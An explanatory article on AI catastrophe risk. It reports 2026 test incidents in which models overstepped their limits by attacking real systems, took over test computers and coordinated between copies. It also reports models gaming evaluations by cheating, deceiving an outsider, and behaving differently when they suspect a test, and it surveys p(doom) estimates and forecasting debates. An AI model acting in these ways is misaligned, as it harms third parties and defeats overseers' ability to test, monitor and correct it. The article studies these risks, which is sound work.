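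Newer models do not always behave better. In September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the July incident, one copy of Mythos 5 left instructions for other copies about how to work together. None of Anthropic's four incidents included this.

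### When a model suspects a test

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. However, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company found that Mythos 5.2 and the related Fable 5.2 were more aware of their own situation than its other recent models. That awareness includes noticing when they are being tested.

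If a model nearly always suspects a test, a low rate of bad behavior in testing can be consistent with very different rates when it suspects nothing. Suppose a hypothetical model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and breaks a rule in 3. If its suspicion makes no difference, it will break rules about 3% of the time when it suspects nothing. If it breaks rules only when it suspects nothing, it did so in 3 of the other 4 scenarios, or 75%. If it breaks rules only when it suspects a test, the rate is zero. Testers could compare the two groups of scenarios, but they would need 2,500 scenarios to get 100 in which the model suspected nothing.

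A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. cheema describes a stricter measure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

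A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse as a result. In AISI's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that did not attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. In other cases, a model behaves worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which models that reasoned more about how they were being judged obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

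When a model suspects it is being tested, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so a model's claim that a test is a simulation does not excuse its bad behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even if the model makes that claim. In April, AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to sabotage safety research without prompting, but it could not rule out that they behaved well because they suspected a test.

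The alternative is to watch models during real work, but that is getting harder too. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Which scenarios the evidence supports

Mythos 5 recklessly used strangers' systems to finish an exercise, which lends some support to the scenario of extinction as a side effect. The incidents also support Yudkowsky's claim that training on hard problems makes systems persistent. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, and the extinction argument needs a system whose goals would still drive it to gather resources after the exercise ended.

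The evidence fits two other scenarios better. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* describes people making elementary mistakes around capable systems. In these cases, one set of testers left the internet connected and another did not think to forbid deception. Anthropic and AISI both tightened their security afterwards, as some readers of that essay had hoped would happen after a near miss. There is also some support for Christiano's first scenario, in which systems pursue measurable targets. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and the experiments on reward-seeking also support this scenario.

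Takeover by stealth would require a system to keep the same hidden aim for months or years. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models did not try to escape oversight. Mythos 5 did deceive an outsider in AISI's test, but it did so to complete its task. The experiments that Uuk and colleagues reviewed show that models can deceive, mostly after researchers have given them a reason to.

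OpenAI had a more worrying incident, in which AI agents under test took over the computers running the test. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. He thinks the main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. If he is right, much of the behavior that a takeover requires can appear without the motive. That makes it more important to test for the motive, but the motive is also what a model could most easily hide if it recognized the test.

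Testing individual models is not enough to assess the scenarios about whole societies. Gradual disempowerment could happen with models that pass every test, so the evidence on it has to come from sources such as job figures and records of how people use chatbots. Permanent rule by a few could also happen with such models, since a perfectly obedient system could serve a dictator. To test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis about accumulating harms, researchers would have to find out how well power grids, financial markets and public trust recover when several fail at once.

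## How likely researchers think these outcomes are

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of what Coxon had said and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* also quotes him admitting that the company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

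Coxon and Hubinger were both talking about future models. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger called the risk from current models low and worried about AI that improves itself. Coxon told CNN that current models could damage infrastructure but could not outsmart people well enough to wipe them out. He still thought things might be out of control by the end of 2027, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

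### What counts as doom

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists several estimates. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, Geoffrey Hinton 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people count only human extinction as doom, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

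The choice of definition can change a p(doom) severalfold. Greenblatt's first estimate was that about one AI takeover in four would end in human extinction. Someone who accepted that and saw a 40% chance of takeover would have a p(doom) of 40% if the term means takeover and 10% if it means extinction. Hubinger's figure is for extinction, so on Greenblatt's ratio it would imply a chance of takeover above 40%. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI at Anthropic, wrote more loosely of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

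Estimates also depend on the period they cover. A steady risk of 10% per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100. But most people who worry about superintelligence expect the danger to peak around the time it arrives, so someone might estimate 10% for the next decade and only a little more for the whole century.

### Surveys of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers to ask about these outcomes, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The 2,778 respondents had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

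The survey's wording affected the answers. When asked about AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median answer of 5%. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Only about 15% of invited researchers took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer.

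In a smaller survey, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett (2021) asked 75 researchers who worked on AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible explanations. These were a takeover by a single superintelligence, the two scenarios from Christiano's *What failure looks like*, a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The respondents disagreed widely, no scenario was a clear favorite, and most had little confidence in their answers. Someone whose p(doom) covers only a hostile superintelligence is therefore leaving out much of what these researchers worried about.

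### Forecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to improve on surveys by giving participants time, arguments to read and rewards for accuracy. Its 2022 tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. Hadshar, who wrote about the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

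Some of that gap may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background reading may also have influenced people, because it listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The general public's median estimate of existential risk as a whole fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the organizers changed the question's format and the examples that came with it. Several participants also complained about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

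The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week debate in 2023 between 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

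The worried participants and the sceptics disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Both groups saw a chance of about 90% that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived.

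The study counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which, for a million years, either the population stays below a million or world output stays under $1 trillion a year. This definition excludes a permanent dictatorship over a rich world and a comfortable population that has lost all influence over its civilization. When the researchers asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and which outcomes to include.

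Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the most informative was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that a real demonstration would change their estimates. On average, though, the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. Another informative question was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people base their estimates partly on the views of those they trust.

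### Forecasts for a slow and a fast future

The institute now also runs a standing panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* as a way to replace bold claims with checkable predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the May and June 2026 round, in which panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of all people within five years. The scenarios included a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both thinking and physical tasks.

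| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

An expert who agreed with both medians and thought the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Most of the panel seems to expect slower progress than in the rapid scenario. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in an earlier round, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050.

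If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That is much higher than the figure for mass death. This outcome is close to permanent rule by a few, though an authoritarian government can still fall.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

Another method is to break the catastrophe into steps. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

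| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building versions that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
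| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. It ranged from about 0.1% to 40% when he used the lowest and highest values he found plausible for each premise, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

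The first two premises look much more likely in late 2026 than they did in 2021, now that AI agents work for hours without help and break into real companies' computers. Treating both as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures would give an overall probability of 9.9%. The other premises depend on questions that progress in AI alone does not settle, such as whether people would respond to early disasters.

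### Multiplying the safeguards that fail

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), lists four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that leave people alone, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goals threaten them. If these are the only ways to survive, the probability of doom is the chance that the barriers fail, times the chance that a ban also fails if they do, and so on through the list.

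Someone who is 90% confident in each safeguard would put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000. At 50% confidence the chance is about 6%, and at 10% it is 66%. In the 2023 study, the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% would correspond to about 81% confidence in each safeguard, and the worried group's 20% to about 33%. The two confidence levels seem much closer together than the two risk estimates.

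Cappelen and colleagues argue that each safeguard faces a serious difficulty. A ban, for example, needs worldwide agreement even though every country would like the benefits of advanced AI. They conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. Svarc questions whether their arguments show that confidence in each safeguard is unreasonable. We can know that an obstacle makes a ban less likely without knowing how much less likely. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues stress that they are considering thousands of years, in which even countries might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. That time span alone makes their estimates hard to compare with a forecast for 2070.

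### Why the same doubts give different answers

A cautious person who never gives a specific claim about the future more than a 40% chance might give each of Carlsmith's six premises 40%. Multiplying those probabilities gives a p(doom) of about 0.4%. If the same person is equally cautious about the four safeguards, they give each a 40% chance of working, and so a 60% chance of failing. Multiplying the chances of failure gives about 13%, more than 30 times the first estimate.

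An argument for doom built on a chain of premises needs all of them to be true, so doubt about any premise is a reason to expect survival. If the argument instead lists safeguards, only one of which must work for humanity to survive, doubt about any safeguard is a reason to expect doom. *AI Survival Stories* presents this second approach as shifting the burden of proof to people who dismiss the risk. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes it as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways it might not.

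The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests using both methods because they err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's premises leave out other routes to catastrophe, such as a human dictator armed with obedient AI, so their product is a lower bound. A list of safeguards can leave out ways to survive, so its product is an upper bound. For example, many powerful AI systems with different goals might prevent one another from taking over, even if people could control none of them. Together, the two methods put the cautious person's p(doom) between 0.4% and 13%. If the lower bound were above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

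The bounds are only as reliable as the probabilities that go into them, and people find it hard to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. Four safeguards that each fail half the time give a p(doom) of 6% if they fail independently, but 50% if they always fail together. A race between countries could make two safeguards fail together by preventing a ban and making companies careless about oversight. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, warns of the limits of such simple models and argues that a person with no opinion about each safeguard should end up with a higher figure than the multiplication first suggests.

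The table sets out what the main estimates count.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | Above 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | None | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
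| Sceptics, 2023 study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts, 2023 study | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| Carlsmith's six premises, 2021 | Permanent loss of human power to AI | 2070 | About 5%, later above 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

### Who has been right so far

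Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have been resolved so far. On the four questions about AI's progress on tests of reasoning and knowledge, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

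In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so the data give little support for trusting people about catastrophe on the grounds that they foresaw this progress. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate across all the subjects, partly because both were too optimistic about climate technology.

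Accuracy in forecasting AI progress may well not carry over to forecasting catastrophe. Forecasters of AI progress get frequent feedback and can use past trends. The risk of catastrophe depends on how AI systems will behave once they are much more capable than people, and on how governments will react, and there are no trends to extrapolate for either. Even perfect foresight about capabilities would settle only the first part of Carlsmith's argument. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk rose more than fourfold when they assumed that very advanced AI would exist by 2070, but only to about 1%.

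The sceptics' record is no better guide. Forecasters who expect little change usually score well, and they would do so in every year before a catastrophe. In the tournament, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change at all.

### Guesswork and falsifiability

Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", although he gives one himself. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

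Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the probability of AI catastrophe is hard to estimate in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from many earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no comparable past cases and no precise model, so the estimates rest on personal judgment and differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan also co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, so he doesn't object to forecasting as such.

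Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different because no measurement today could show whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to strengthen defenses that help in many possible futures, such as cybersecurity, rather than choose policies by multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss.

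AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that labeling a risk speculative doesn't justify giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports this view better than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's, because astronomers took a 2% chance of impact seriously and kept measuring, even though the true risk might have been zero. Carlsmith adds that people who decline to give a number still act as if they had one, because every policy is a bet about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to precise calculations is stronger, since an estimate that moves from 5% to 10% with a change of wording can't settle whether a costly rule is worth it.

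Their expectation that dangerous systems would fail early tests is weaker. They imagine that a robot sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible would ignore traffic laws, and that its owners would soon notice and correct this. But Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the behavior behind its 2026 break-ins.

Heidy Khlaaf objects that the predictions can't be proved wrong, and in the Scripps News story she compared such claims to religious arguments. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI startup Mechanize, makes a similar complaint about the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

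The final outcome can hardly test these forecasts. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to check them, and survival would provide little evidence. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, and one sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and the other 0.1%. If humanity is still alive ten years later, that person's trust in the first should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

The steps that lead to the outcome are easier to test. *AI 2027* put dates on its events, and its writers had to concede that progress might be slower. Experiments on reward-seeking tested whether training can produce models that follow their grader instead of their developers. The evaluations that the sceptics and the worried experts agreed on in 2023 could have come out either way. Khlaaf's objection is most serious for the claim that an AI is hiding its aims, since a system that hides them well behaves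 like a safe one. To rule out hidden aims, researchers would need a reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal activity.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some sceptics think frightening warnings help AI companies by making their products seem powerful and worth a large investment. The September warnings came as Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing".

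This explanation does not fit the posts well. Coxon quit his job, and Hubinger said publicly that his own employer had no plan for the central problem. Coxon said that his warning was not a stunt and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private.

The kind of people who choose to work on AI is a more plausible source of bias than a desire to sell it. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work at AI companies, and they may overestimate both its dangers and its benefits. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, which could mean that they know more or that they have spent longer among worried colleagues. Carlsmith acknowledged the same weakness in his own case, because most of the friends and coworkers with whom he discussed the issue were already worried about it.

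Other critics accept that the warnings are sincere but think they distract from present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that those problems should come first, partly because of some evidence that AI progress had slowed. Progress in 2026 has removed that reason, but the argument that people are already being harmed still applies.

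AI companies also have commercial reasons both to oppose and to support a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of AI development. A slowdown would cost their employers sales, though it might also protect the leading companies from competitors trying to catch up.
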